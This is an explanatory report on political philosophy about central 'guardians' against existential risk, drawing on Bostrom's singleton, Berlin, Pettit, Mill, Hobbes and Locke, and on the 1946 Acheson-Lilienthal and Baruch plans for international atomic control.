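# Freedom and safety in proposals for a central guardian against existential risks

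## What a guardian is and which freedoms it limits

Political philosophers have long argued about how much freedom people should give up for protection, usually the state's protection from each other and from foreign armies. Since the atomic bomb, some writers have extended the argument to dangers that could end human history, and a few have concluded that separate states are too weak or too divided to cope. They want a central power that can watch and stop anyone who might cause a catastrophe. The candidates include a world authority over atomic energy, a global surveillance system and a very powerful AI. In this report, a guardian is any central power, human or machine, that can force everyone to refrain from acts that could cause a catastrophe.

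### Existential risk and the case for prevention

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave an early definition of it as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord later defined it as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (quoted in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis).

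Whether a disaster counts as existential depends heavily on whether it is permanent. Bostrom puts a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years among the disasters humanity could recover from, so it falls outside the definition however horrible it is. The same empire could fall inside the definition if it had no prospect of ending. It would then be an example of lock-in, a state of affairs (such as a regime or a set of values) that nobody can change any more. A badly made guardian could therefore itself be an existential catastrophe.

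"Potential" is harder to define. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what an existential catastrophe is, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. The definition matters politically. Bostrom's 2002 classification counts as an existential disaster a future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his term for a society of beings greatly enhanced by technology. Many people would not call that a disaster. Most people would agree on preventing extinction, but a guardian of humanity's potential would first have to settle what that potential is.

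Punishing offenders afterwards, as the law does with most crimes, would not work for existential catastrophes. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people normally manage danger by trial and error, limiting the damage and doing better next time, but that an existential catastrophe allows no next time. Extinction would also leave no court. The threat of punishment might still deter people beforehand, but only those who care what happens to them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom assumes that a few actors would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, and he calls them the "apocalyptic residual". If some future technology let any one of them do it, deterring nearly everybody would not be enough.

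To prevent a disaster, a guardian has to act on estimates of risk. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time because people can only act on their best estimate. That seems right as a rule for decisions, but it means a guardian will sometimes stop harmless activities, and nobody may ever find out that they were harmless.

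### The singleton

The most complete form of central power is what Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could challenge.

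A guardian need not be a singleton. An international inspectorate that could close any laboratory on Earth would be a guardian, but not a singleton if its member states could vote to abolish it. The appeal of a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve. Safety from extinction is a public good, which means everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so everyone has a reason to leave the work to others.

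The drawback of a singleton is that no one outside it can check it. When a single state goes bad, Bostrom notes, rivals may overtake it or invade, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours give reformers a model. A bad singleton faces none of this, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. John Stuart Mill described a similar worry about early rulers in *On Liberty* (1859), comparing the ruler to a strong bird of prey that keeps lesser vultures off the flock but is just as keen to eat it. The traditional remedy was to limit the ruler's power, with rebellion as the last resort, but a singleton can by definition defeat a rebellion.

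### Two kinds of freedom

How much freedom a guardian takes away depends on what freedom is, and two accounts lead to very different answers. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1958) described negative liberty, the absence of interference by others. If a warden locks a park gate and a woman can't walk home that way, she loses a little negative liberty. If a flood closed the path instead, she would lose none, because only interference by people counts. Negative liberty depends on how far control reaches, not on who holds it, so Berlin accepts that a liberal-minded despot could leave subjects with more of it than a democracy does.

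Non-domination is freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, argues for it in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). One of Pettit's examples is an employee whom the boss may legally fire at will. The boss is kind and has never threatened anyone. The employee speaks freely and takes long lunches, but only while the boss's goodwill lasts. Berlin had compared free choice to a row of open doors. Pettit objects that all the doors may be open while a doorkeeper could still shut any of them.

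A guardian that could stop anyone from doing anything, but never did, would leave everyone's negative liberty intact while taking away their non-domination in every choice it could interfere with. Bostrom imagines something close to this, a machine singleton that enforces a few background conditions and that people would hardly notice from day to day.

A working guardian would intervene slightly more than an idle one, since it would stop anyone who tried to build a doomsday weapon. On Berlin's account, people lose that option even if nobody ever tries to use it, because negative liberty includes options people do not want. Few would miss it, but the loss of non-domination is far wider, because a power that can stop a weapon-builder can very likely stop a journalist too.

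Some philosophers deny that this second loss is separate. They object that "non-domination" is only an obscure term for *secure* non-interference, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry traces back to William Paley in 1785. If Paley was right, a guardian that is almost certain never to abuse its power takes away almost no freedom. Pettit's defenders reply with the case of a slave who learns to read the master's moods and so is beaten less and less. The slave is better off and more secure, but it sounds wrong to say that the slave is becoming free.

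That example is hard to answer when the master's mood is the only safeguard. But Pettit counts power as domination only when the people under it do not control it. In one of his illustrations, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can then refuse her the key without dominating her, because he is following her instructions. A guardian might be in Bob's position if the people it governed had equal shares of control over it. However, Andrea can get the key back the next day, and it is much less clear whether people could ever take power back from a guardian strong enough to stop all of them. Some philosophers raise the same doubt about even a benevolent AI.

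It makes sense to consider how much of people's lives is regulated as well as whether the regulation is under popular control. A community could regulate its members' lives down to the smallest detail under known and properly controlled rules. Nobody there would be dominated, but most people would still not want to live there.

### Harm to others and a person's own good

Both accounts help to say what a guardian costs. Neither settles when the cost is justified. Mill's answer is the harm principle: society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not enough. Other people may argue or plead with someone who is about to do something foolish, but they may not force the person to stop. Mill meant the rule for adults and exempted children. (The essay also exempts what it calls "backward" societies, an exception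 that let Mill defend despotism over them.)

Paternalism is what the principle rules out: interfering with people against their will, on the ground that it is for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry is a standard one. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent;
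3. X does it *only because* X believes it will improve Y's welfare, which includes keeping Y from harm, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

The third condition causes trouble when the interferer has more than one reason, and guardians nearly always do.

### A ship with 100 people on board

A wooden ship is carrying 100 people across an ocean. Ninety of them want the captain to ban open flames. The other ten like to smoke and cook on deck, and they know the risk of fire and would accept it. A fire anywhere would sink the whole ship, so the captain cannot protect the ninety while letting the ten take that risk.

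Suppose one of the ten, Tom, wants to light a stove. Lighting it would endanger Tom, nine people who accept the danger and ninety who do not. A ban would prevent harm to the ninety, and Mill holds that a "definite risk of damage" to other people takes an act out of the province of liberty. The ban would also be paternalistic insofar as it protected Tom from his own choice.

The nine are an unusual case because Tom's stove threatens them but they do not object. Dworkin discusses a similar case, a ban on making cigarettes. The manufacturer harms other people, but the smokers have agreed to the harm, so Dworkin classes the ban as a form of paternalism ("impure" paternalism, since it restricts people beyond those it protects). A ban on polluting the air is not paternalism, because the people who breathe the air have not agreed to the harm. Restricting Tom is therefore impure paternalism when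 it is done to protect the nine, but not when it is done to protect the ninety, who have not agreed to the risk.

Suppose open flames carry a 2 per cent chance of destroying the ship and killing everyone aboard, and a ban removes that risk. The ban then saves two lives on average, 1.8 among the people who asked for it and 0.2 among those who did not want it. A captain who defends the ban by citing the two lives saved relies on paternalism for a tenth of the justification.

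On a strict reading of Dworkin's third condition, the captain's ban is not paternalistic, because the captain did not act *only* for the good of the ten. Dworkin asks whether that condition is too strong, and for cases like this one it probably is. If "only" becomes "partly", the ban is both paternalistic and a protection of others. The paternalistic reason may also be unnecessary, since the 1.8 lives saved among the others could well justify the ban without the 0.2 saved among the ten. But people who argue for guardians tend to count everyone who would survive, including those who would rather have taken the risk.

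The example raises three questions that apply to any guardian. One is how much freedom people should give up for how much safety. Suppose some passengers break the ban, so it cuts the risk only from 2 per cent to 0.5. Searching the cabins for matches would bring it down to 0.2, and locking everyone in at night to 0.1. The ban saves 1.5 lives on average, the searches another 0.3 and the locks another 0.1, while each step is more intrusive than the last. Mill had a related reason for thinking prevention far more open to abuse than punishment. He argued that almost anything a person may legitimately do can fairly be described as making some crime easier.

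Mill's compromise on the sale of poisons was a register of each buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose. It leaves honest buyers free to buy poison and makes poisoners easier to catch. But a register would be useless after a catastrophe that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to consult it. Bostrom points out that counting future generations multiplies the harm of an existential catastrophe, so a tiny cut in the risk can seem to outweigh almost any loss of liberty. Anyone who reasons this way needs a separate reason to limit how much liberty a guardian may take away.

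A tie-breaker is whoever, or whatever rule, decides when preferences or rights conflict and no agreement is reached. If the ship's passengers vote 90 to 10 to ban flames, the harm principle supports the same result. If only ten want the ban, the vote allows flames, but the harm principle can still justify a ban, because those ten face a danger from other people that they never accepted, and Mill's rule does not depend on how many people support the ban. The principle does not guarantee them a ban, since Mill says that harm to others *can* justify interference but denies that it always does. Requiring unanimity would let the ten opponents in the first case veto the ban, and they could then expose ninety unwilling people to fire. There is no neutral default, because the ship either has flames on it or does not.

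Pettit proposes judging the procedure. Under his "tough-luck test", people who lose a decision should have reason to see the loss as bad luck, not as the work of a will hostile or indifferent to them. The ten could perhaps see the ban that way if they had an equal say and the passengers could replace the captain. The same ban would fail the test if nobody could remove the captain.

It also matters whose good the captain is acting for. Suppose the ten who want to light a stove were in a second boat, well out of range of the ship. If the captain still forbade the stove, the reason would have to be their own good, and Mill would permit no more than a warning, though later writers such as Joel Feinberg would first check that the choice was really voluntary. If the captain allowed it, the ban on the ship was for the other ninety. Humanity currently has no second boat where some people could take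 such risks without endangering the rest. A guardian against existential risks can therefore always point to the people who want its protection, and it never has to show how it would treat the others if they were on their own.

The ban might not be purely paternalistic even if everyone alive consented to the risk. If all 100 passengers accepted the risk of fire, nobody on board could complain of harm from the others. But extinction would also prevent later generations from existing, and Bostrom includes them in the count. Philosophers disagree about whether never coming to exist can be a harm. If it can, a gamble that everyone alive accepts still harms others, and a guardian could forbid it without breaking Mill's rule.

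## Hobbes's sovereign as protector and arbiter

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no ruler should set one up and hand over almost all their power to it, creating a sovereign they could not lawfully limit or replace. Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War, and he wanted to prevent another civil war, not human extinction. But many later arguments for a guardian share his reasoning that people who cannot trust each other are safer if one power can force all of them to keep the peace.

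### From equality to war

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he writes that they differ in strength, but never by enough to make anyone safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest "by secret machination" or with the help of others. He thinks people are even more equal in wisdom, and half-jokingly offers as evidence that everyone is content with their own share.

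People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. If two of them want the same field and can't both have it, they become enemies. Whoever gets the field can expect others to band together and take it, and the new owners can expect the same. This mistrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence", leads to "anticipation", or overpowering others before they become dangerous. Some people also fight for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

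The result is a war "of every man, against every man". Hobbes counts it as war whenever people know that others are ready to fight, even if no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. People in this condition have little reason to plant, build or trade, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in a state of nature. To show how people would behave without a government, he pointed to civil wars and to his readers' own habits. They locked their doors at night, and their chests even at home, despite the protection of laws and armed officers. Locked doors show that people mistrust some of their neighbours, which is much weaker evidence than his argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*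 entry points out that family, friendship and shared religion would hold many people together without a government, though small groups might then fight each other for the same reasons as individuals.

Very destructive technology would strengthen Hobbes's premise of natural equality, which requires only that the weakest can kill the strongest. If a few people could make a sufficiently lethal pathogen, the weakest could kill everyone.

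### Two neighbours who would rather not fight

Suppose Ruth and Sam farm neighbouring land and there is no government. Each can wait or attack. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them, with Ruth's first.

| | Sam waits | Sam attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **Ruth attacks** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both of them like peace best. Ruth would wait if she were sure that Sam would wait, because 10 is better than 8, and she would attack if she were sure that he would attack, because 4 is better than 0. But she has to guess. If *p* is the probability that Sam attacks, waiting gives her 10 × (1 − *p*) on average and attacking gives her 8 × (1 − *p*) + 4*p*, so attacking is better whenever *p* is more than a third.

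Sam does the same calculation about Ruth. He may think she is peaceful and still worry that she will attack because she is afraid of him. If each thinks the other's chance of attacking is above a third, both attack and get 4 each instead of 10. Pomona College's course notes, *The State of Nature*, describe how two people who don't want to attack each other can end up fighting in this way.

The notes use a slightly different table, in which the best outcome is to attack someone who waits. Changing the 8s above to 12s has this effect. Attacking is then better for Ruth whatever Sam does, and the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma. It fits people who want each other's land, but it doesn't really explain fighting out of fear, because Ruth would attack Sam even if she knew he was harmless. Michael Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, rejects the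 prisoner's dilemma as a reading of Hobbes. In an assurance game, such as the table with the 8s, each side would prefer to keep the peace if it could count on the other to do the same.

Hobbes seems to have had both kinds of people in mind. He says some enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but cannot survive for long if they only defend themselves.

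Now suppose a ruler takes 5 from anyone who attacks.

| | Sam waits | Sam attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| **Ruth attacks** | 3, 0 | −1, −1 |

Waiting is now the best choice for both Ruth and Sam, whatever the other does. The penalty also works in the prisoner's dilemma, where attacking a peaceful neighbour would bring in 7 instead of 12. Since each can see that the other has no reason to attack, they also stop fearing each other, and the ruler may never have to punish anyone. Hobbes says in chapter 15 that the punishment must be "greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking their agreements. The most that Ruth can gain by attacking is 4, so a penalty of 5 is enough if the ruler always catches her. If the ruler caught only half of all attackers, the penalty would have to be more than 8.

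Hobbes's sovereign is a good solution for frightened people, but it does little about Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the few people whom no penalty deters. Hobbes thought fear was the one passion a ruler could rely on, but he admits in the same chapter that most people would rather risk their lives than go without revenge.

In chapter 18, Hobbes also gives the sovereign the right to do whatever it thinks necessary "beforehand" to keep the peace, including deciding who may speak to crowds and who examines books before publication. He reasons that people's actions come from their opinions. A guardian could use the same reasoning to justify controlling the teaching of dangerous science, and it would be hard to say where that control should end.

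### A covenant that leaves the sovereign out

Ruth and Sam cannot get the same result by making promises. Hobbes argues in chapter 14 that without a power to enforce an agreement, any reasonable suspicion makes it void, because whoever keeps it first is at the other's mercy. In chapter 17 he writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words." A small alliance does not help much, since a slightly larger one can defeat it, and an alliance for a single war falls apart once the common enemy has gone. People therefore need a common power that lasts. A guardian would also have to last, because nobody can uninvent a dangerous technology.

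To create this power, each person agrees with every other person to give their right to govern themselves to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. Because the agreement is between the future subjects, the sovereign receives their power without promising them anything.

Hobbes has two reasons for leaving the sovereign out of the contract. The sovereign could not make a contract with the people as a whole, because until they have a sovereign they are only a crowd of individuals. If it made a separate contract with each of them, someone would sooner or later accuse it of breaking the terms. With no judge to settle the dispute, they would have to fight over it, which is what they set up the sovereign to avoid.

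Hobbes holds that subjects authorise everything their sovereign does. Since nobody can wrong themselves, he concludes that a sovereign can act wickedly but can never wrong its subjects. If that were right, no act of a guardian could be paternalistic, because paternalism requires interfering with people without their consent.

However, Hobbes counts even submission under threat of death as consent. The majority chooses the sovereign, and anyone who refuses to accept the choice may "justly be destroyed by the rest". In chapter 20 he adds that a conqueror has the same rights as a chosen sovereign over people who submitted to save their lives. But someone who agrees under such a threat has not consented in the sense that matters for paternalism. If the ten smokers on the ship gave in to the captain because he was armed, he would still be overriding their wishes.

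Keeping the peace is mostly not paternalistic, because it protects people from each other. Hobbes says that drunkenness and other ways people ruin only themselves have no bearing on his topic. But he gives subjects no right that would stop a sovereign from banning drink.

### Whose reason decides

Hobbes's case for an arbiter comes much earlier in the book, in chapter 5, and begins with an example from bookkeeping. Two people disagree about the total of an account. There is a correct total, but neither person's reasoning guarantees it, and neither does agreement among many people. The two must therefore choose an arbiter and both accept the arbiter's decision. Otherwise they will come to blows, or the dispute will never end.

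Hobbes says that when people who think themselves wiser than everyone else demand that "right reason" settle a dispute, they only want their own reason to settle it. He compares them to card players who, after the trump suit has been chosen, want whichever suit they hold most of to count as trumps.

The parties in this argument only need to accept the arbitrator's decision; the arbitrator does not have to be wiser than they are. Hobbes later adds that nobody is fit to judge their own case, and that nobody who stands to gain from one side winning should arbitrate. His own sovereign breaks this sensible rule. Subjects may sue the sovereign over a debt or a piece of land under existing law, but they cannot sue when it takes something by virtue of its power. Hobbes would say that somebody has to make the final decision. That may be true, but it leaves subjects without the rule's protection in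 the disputes where they need it most.

If two people are arguing about a boundary, almost any ruling they both accept, even a mistaken one, is better than a fight. But if they are arguing about whether an experiment could destroy the world, and the arbiter wrongly rules that it is safe, everyone dies even though both sides accepted the ruling. An arbiter of existential risks therefore has to make rulings that are correct as well as final, and Hobbes argues only that they should be final.

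An arbiter that wrongly bans an activity can lift the ban later, but it can't undo an existential catastrophe caused by an activity it allowed. This is a reason to require strong evidence that an activity is safe before anyone goes ahead with it. Hobbes's sovereign could adopt such a rule, but nobody could make the sovereign follow it.

On the other hand, people can less easily avoid making a shared decision when a danger threatens all of them. Two people who disagree about religion can worship separately, but the passengers on the ship could not deal with fire separately. Hobbes says little about how an arbiter should weigh what different people want, a problem that later theorists studied mathematically.

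### What freedom remains

No sovereign can make a rule for everything, and where there is no law, subjects may do as they like. Hobbes's examples in chapter 21 are buying and selling, and choosing where to live, what to eat, what work to do and how to bring up children. That could be a lot of freedom, but the sovereign can take any of it away by making a new law. In England, for example, people could take back their land by force from someone who had wrongly occupied it, until a statute ended that liberty.

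This is a clear case of what Pettit calls domination, but Hobbes would not have objected to it. Hobbes notes that Lucca had "Libertas" written on its turrets, but he denies that anyone there had more freedom from the state's demands than a subject of the sultan in Constantinople. Like Berlin after him, he looks at what the law stops people from doing rather than who controls the law.

Subjects also keep the right to resist being killed. They set up the sovereign to stay alive, so Hobbes thinks nobody could have meant to give this right away. They may refuse an order to kill or wound themselves, or to go without food or medicine, and they need not confess to a crime without a promise of pardon. The sovereign may still put them to death, even if they are innocent, and nobody else may use force to defend them. A man ordered to fight may often send a substitute, but not when the country needs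 everyone who can bear arms.

Some readers have thought that Hobbes grants subjects too much for his own purposes. Bishop Bramhall, a contemporary of Hobbes, called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". On Hobbes's account, subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that if each subject judges whether the protection is good enough, people seem never to have really left the state of nature.

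An ordinary state can safely leave people a right to resist. Hobbes observes that armed men lead criminals to execution because everyone expects the criminals to fight back, but one prisoner's struggles do not endanger the country. If the prisoner could set off a doomsday weapon, a single success would be fatal, so the guardian would have to disarm people long before they had any reason to resist. The emergency exception to the right to refuse dangerous service would probably grow as well. If humanity's survival always depended on everyone's cooperation, that right could disappear for good.

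### Polecats, foxes and lions

John Locke, writing a generation later, thought that even the state of nature was better than living under an absolute ruler. He considered Hobbes's covenant a very odd bargain, in which people who are afraid of each other agree that all but one of them will live under laws. That one person keeps the freedom of the state of nature and gains an army and freedom from punishment. Locke compares the others to people foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but think themselves safe when lions devour them.

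Locke's main objection to an absolute ruler is that people whom the ruler harms have nobody to appeal to, and this objection doesn't depend on the ruler being cruel. He accepts that such a ruler may well keep order among the subjects, but compares this to a farmer who stops working animals from hurting each other because he profits from them. Locke wanted an assembly to make the laws and its members to live under them like everyone else.

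Hobbes had already answered this kind of objection in *Leviathan*. He says that the worst any government does to its people in general is "scarce sensible" (barely noticeable) beside the miseries of a civil war. He adds that rulers gain nothing by weakening their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on theirs. He also argues that any power able to limit the sovereign would itself be the real sovereign. In chapter 29, he says that a judge placed above the sovereign would need another judge above it, and so on without end. He also rejects dividing power between several bodies, because he thinks they will eventually fight. He blames the English Civil War on the belief that power was divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons.

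The argument about endless judges works only if each judge stands above another, but judges can also check each other in a circle. A court can overrule a minister, a legislature can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the legislature. The United States has divided power in roughly this way since 1789. Its civil war in the 1860s could support Hobbes's case against divided power, but it has not had another in the 160 years since. The French and Russian monarchies held undivided power and still fell in the revolutions that began in 1789 and 1917.

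Hobbes is right, though, that a check on power works only while people with weapons respect it. A court cannot do much if the army ignores its rulings. Locke's assembly could also oppress a minority that always loses the vote.

Locke's comparison depends on lions being more dangerous than polecats. Kings were more dangerous than robbers in the seventeenth century, but they might not be if one robber could kill everyone. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 5 per cent without a guardian and 1 per cent with one, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the guardian would become a permanent tyranny. The guardian would be worth having only if permanent tyranny were less than 40 per cent as bad as extinction, because people would be accepting a 10 per cent risk of tyranny to cut the risk of extinction by 4 percentage points. Hobbes thought bad government was a minor evil, so he would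 probably have accepted the guardian.

Hobbes's case for wanting a protector is stronger when applied to a guardian against existential risks, but his reasons for trusting the protector may not apply. His sovereign needs healthy subjects to fight its wars and pay its taxes. It can also fall, since sovereignty has in it "many seeds of a natural mortality". A guardian that could do without soldiers and taxpayers would have less reason to look after people, and if it were a singleton, they could not count on it collapsing.

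The case against dividing power depends on how people divide it. If ten countries can each license a dangerous experiment, the most careless of them decides for the whole world, which seems to support Hobbes's demand for a single authority. But if three bodies within one country must all agree before anyone runs the experiment, the most cautious body decides. This division makes people safer but less free, because any one of the three can also forbid something harmless.

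Hobbes left the ten countries without a ruler. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, but he thought their subjects could still work and prosper within their borders. The atomic bomb made this much harder to believe, and in 1946 American officials extended his argument for a sovereign from persons to states.

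## The 1946 plan for a world atomic authority

In January 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the new United Nations had just set up a commission to deal with them. The US Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, what to propose. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Another of the five, Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that an international body should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.

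### Owning the mines

The consultants had started with a simpler idea, in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. But a peaceful atomic industry and a bomb programme involve most of the same steps. Both require mining and refining uranium, and both may involve enriching it or turning some of it into plutonium. An inspector at a lawful plant would therefore have to work out what its owners meant to do with the material.

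This would be very intrusive. By one estimate, a single plant that enriches uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people of every rank as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good engineers would want such a dreary job, and pointed out that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

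The 1946 plan proposed to make inspection simpler by changing what was illegal. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to track what happens to the ore. If only an international Atomic Development Authority may mine it, anyone else's uranium mine is a "red light", whatever its owner says it is for. The Authority would also have a monopoly on enriching uranium, making plutonium and studying atomic explosives. It needed to do the explosives research itself to recognise new dangers before anyone else did.

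Everything else would stay in national or private hands, some of it under licence. Hospitals could use radioactive tracers, universities could run small reactors, and companies could run power stations on fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in bombs. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from outside the monopoly.

On the ship in the first section, each extra bit of safety cost more freedom than the last. The consultants had found a case where a total ban on a few activities could replace a much wider search. Very few people want to enrich uranium, and many would mind inspectors asking about their children's degree courses. The bargain was available only because uranium is the one natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were known in only a few places. (Some present proposals for AI treaties look for a similar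 bottleneck, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the 1946 plan for its lessons.)

The Authority would still have needed to look for secret mines and factories. Its geologists would have had the right to enter any region. The consultants suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to something like the International Court. This would work roughly like a search warrant, except that the court could only ask the state to let the Authority in.

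The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its own plants, because any military guard would be "little more than a token" against the country where the plant stood. They wanted the plants and stockpiles spread around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others could seize the ones on theirs. According to Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a history written for Congress, they thought a country would then need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. The other countries could use the year to arm themselves or go to war. The Authority was therefore only part of a guardian, since it could raise the alarm but would rely on other countries to stop the offender.

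### Sure punishment and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American plan to the UN commission. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept most of the consultants' design for the Authority and added penalties. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous plant without a licence. He also suggested that individuals could be put on trial, as was then happening at Nuremberg.

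Baruch was repeating Hobbes's point that covenants without the sword are only words. Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed the idea when he met them, apparently because they thought it unworkable. Baruch replied that a warning of perhaps three months to a year was not much security, and he got Truman's approval.

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if none of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) vetoed the decision, so any of the five could build a bomb and then veto its own punishment. Baruch told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He said there would be no time for a long discussion, and stressed that he wanted to limit the veto only for atomic energy. The Americans argued that this was fair because states would have agreed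 to it when they signed the treaty.

A veto over one's own punishment breaks Hobbes's rule against judging one's own case, so removing it seems a sound rule for choosing a tie-breaker. But the Soviet Union had good reason to ask who would judge instead. The Security Council needed seven votes to act, and most of its eleven members were friendly to the United States. When the commission voted on the American proposals that December, only Poland joined the Soviet Union in abstaining, and in 1948 the General Assembly backed the plan by 40 votes to 6. Without the veto, the Americans could expect to win nearly every dispute with the Soviets. That would fail Pettit's tough-luck test, since the losers would have had good reason to blame a hostile majority.

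The Americans understood this worry because they had shared it a year earlier. Wu recounts that American officials had looked for ways to let the Council override one permanent member, but gave up because the administration would not let other countries send American forces to war without its consent.

Removing the veto would probably not have made punishment any surer either. Punishing the Soviet Union meant fighting it, and its army would have been just as strong without the veto. A veto also could not stop other countries from fighting in self-defence, a right that the Charter already recognised. An American memorandum suggested that the treaty could count some preparations for an atomic attack as an "armed attack". The Americans could have kept the veto and still had much of what Baruch wanted. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic"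 on the day of the speech.

In 1947 the Soviets proposed that the control body could make its own decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases", but the Americans never found out which cases those were. Wu cites a historian who thought the offer could have moved the argument from the veto to a less sensitive subject, the powers of the control body.

### Disarm first or inspect first

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply on 19 June. According to a cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) sent home that evening, he proposed a treaty under which states would promise not to use or make atomic weapons and would destroy all their stocks within three months of signing. A committee would meanwhile consider how to police production and punish violators.

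The Americans wanted international control to come before disarmament. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and take control of it, then take over the dangerous plants stage by stage. Once the system was in "effective operation", the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Baruch gave no date for this.

Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Under the Soviet sequence, it would have given up this whole advantage within three months in return for a promise that nobody could check. It had also sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union still had a very large army. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm against the United States.

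Under the order of steps the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to let in foreign surveyors, give up control of its uranium and stop its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Barnard and colleagues had assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". That assurance probably helped the plan politically in Washington, but the report was on public sale for 20 cents, so people in Moscow could read it too.

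Gromyko complained at length in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947) that the plan aimed at a monopoly for one country and put off the ban on bombs indefinitely. He pointed out that states had managed to ban poison gas. The 1925 treaty banning it did not provide for inspectors, and the main powers did not gas each other's armies in the Second World War. But they kept large stocks of gas throughout the war, so fear of retaliation may explain their restraint better than the treaty does.

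As in Hobbes's state of nature, neither side could safely go first. People can sometimes solve this problem by taking small steps. If Ruth and Sam have ten guns each and hand them in one at a time, a cheat gains only one gun. This was harder in 1946 because the Americans had bombs to give up, while the Soviets had secrecy about where their factories and mines were. A state can't regain that secrecy once it has let surveyors in, and even a few hidden bombs would matter a great deal if nobody else had any.

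Perhaps no order of steps would have worked. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway also points out that Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and that the cables do not show that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

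The commission approved its first report, based largely on the American proposals, on 31 December 1946. It issued two more, and in the third, in May 1948, it admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union used its veto, which the plan would have limited, to block a resolution approving all three reports. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, and the UN suspended the talks in November.

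### Russell's threat

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, supported Baruch's proposals but wanted a much stronger authority. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946) he argued that an international government must have the only atomic bombs, the only air force, the only battleships and whatever else would make it "irresistible". Such a government would rule over states as Hobbes's sovereign rules over individuals. Baruch's Authority would have had no army, and the consultants had not planned for it to keep any bombs.

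Russell hoped that the Soviet Union would join willingly. If it did not, he thought the other countries should put pressure on it, "even to the extent of risking war", while the Americans still had their monopoly. In 1946 he was fairly sure that the Soviets would give in. But in a letter in May 1948 he wrote that he did not think they would yield without a war, and that a war would be worth it even if it devastated Western Europe.

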